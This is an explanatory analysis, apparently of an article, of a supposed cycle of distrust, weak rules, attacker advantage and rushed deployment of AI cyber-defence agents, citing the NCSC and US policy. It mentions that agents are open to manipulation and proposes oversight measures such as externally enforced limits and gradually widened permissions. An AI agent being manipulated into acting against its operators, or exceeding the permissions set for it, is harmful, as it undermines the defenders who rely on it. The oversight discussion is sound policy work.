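1. Agents are opaque, unreliable and open to manipulation, so operators do not trust them.
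2. Organisations that distrust agents delay using them, which leaves policymakers without the experience to write good rules.
3. Without good rules, advances in AI reach attackers as easily as defenders.
4. Attackers' progress then pushes defenders to deploy agents before anyone has fixed the original technical faults.

They reached this view through three months of weekly meetings, published research, and the experience of the team and some anonymous experts. They call the analysis interpretive and did not measure how strongly each problem affects the next.

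Technical faults do not reliably make people distrust a machine. In experiments, people have followed wrong advice from machines, and have also disagreed with recommendations they believed came from an AI. Fixing an agent's faults would therefore not guarantee that people trusted it to the right degree, and some organisations may deploy a weak agent because they trust it too much.

The link from distrust to poor rules is more plausible, but incomplete. The article says that no organisation has specifically addressed the new problems of autonomous AI. The five-country guidance and the US testing rule now address some of them, before cyber defence agents are in wide use. It is still unclear which changes should trigger a retest, and experience would settle that kind of detail. Policymakers could get some of that experience from exercises and contests without waiting for deployment.

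The third link is the weakest. Criminals and hostile states do not follow the rules that govern a hospital's defence agent, and many of the attackers the NCSC has seen this autumn use cheap open models. Rules about who may use the most capable models could slow some attackers down. Dotterrer and colleagues propose such rules, with special versions for military users. Governing how defenders supervise their own agents is a separate task that can proceed independently.

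There is plenty of evidence for the pressure in the fourth link. The NCSC cites the speed of AI-driven attacks as the reason for Cyber Shield, and the White House strategy promises to adopt agents for the same contest with attackers. It is less clear whether the pressure leads defenders to deploy unready agents, because they have alternatives. The NCSC believes ordinary security practice would stop nearly all the AI-driven attacks it has seen since September.

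Each of the four problems probably does slow progress on the others, but the loop looks easier to break than the article suggests. A limit that other software enforces works even if nobody trusts or understands the agent's policy. An organisation could let an agent place short blocks on a few unimportant machines, compare its choices with those of analysts, and widen its permissions as results came in. This would build technical knowledge and trust while giving rule-makers experience. The organisation should rely mainly on recent results when it decides whether to widen permissions, because a good record against earlier attackers becomes less informative as attackers change.
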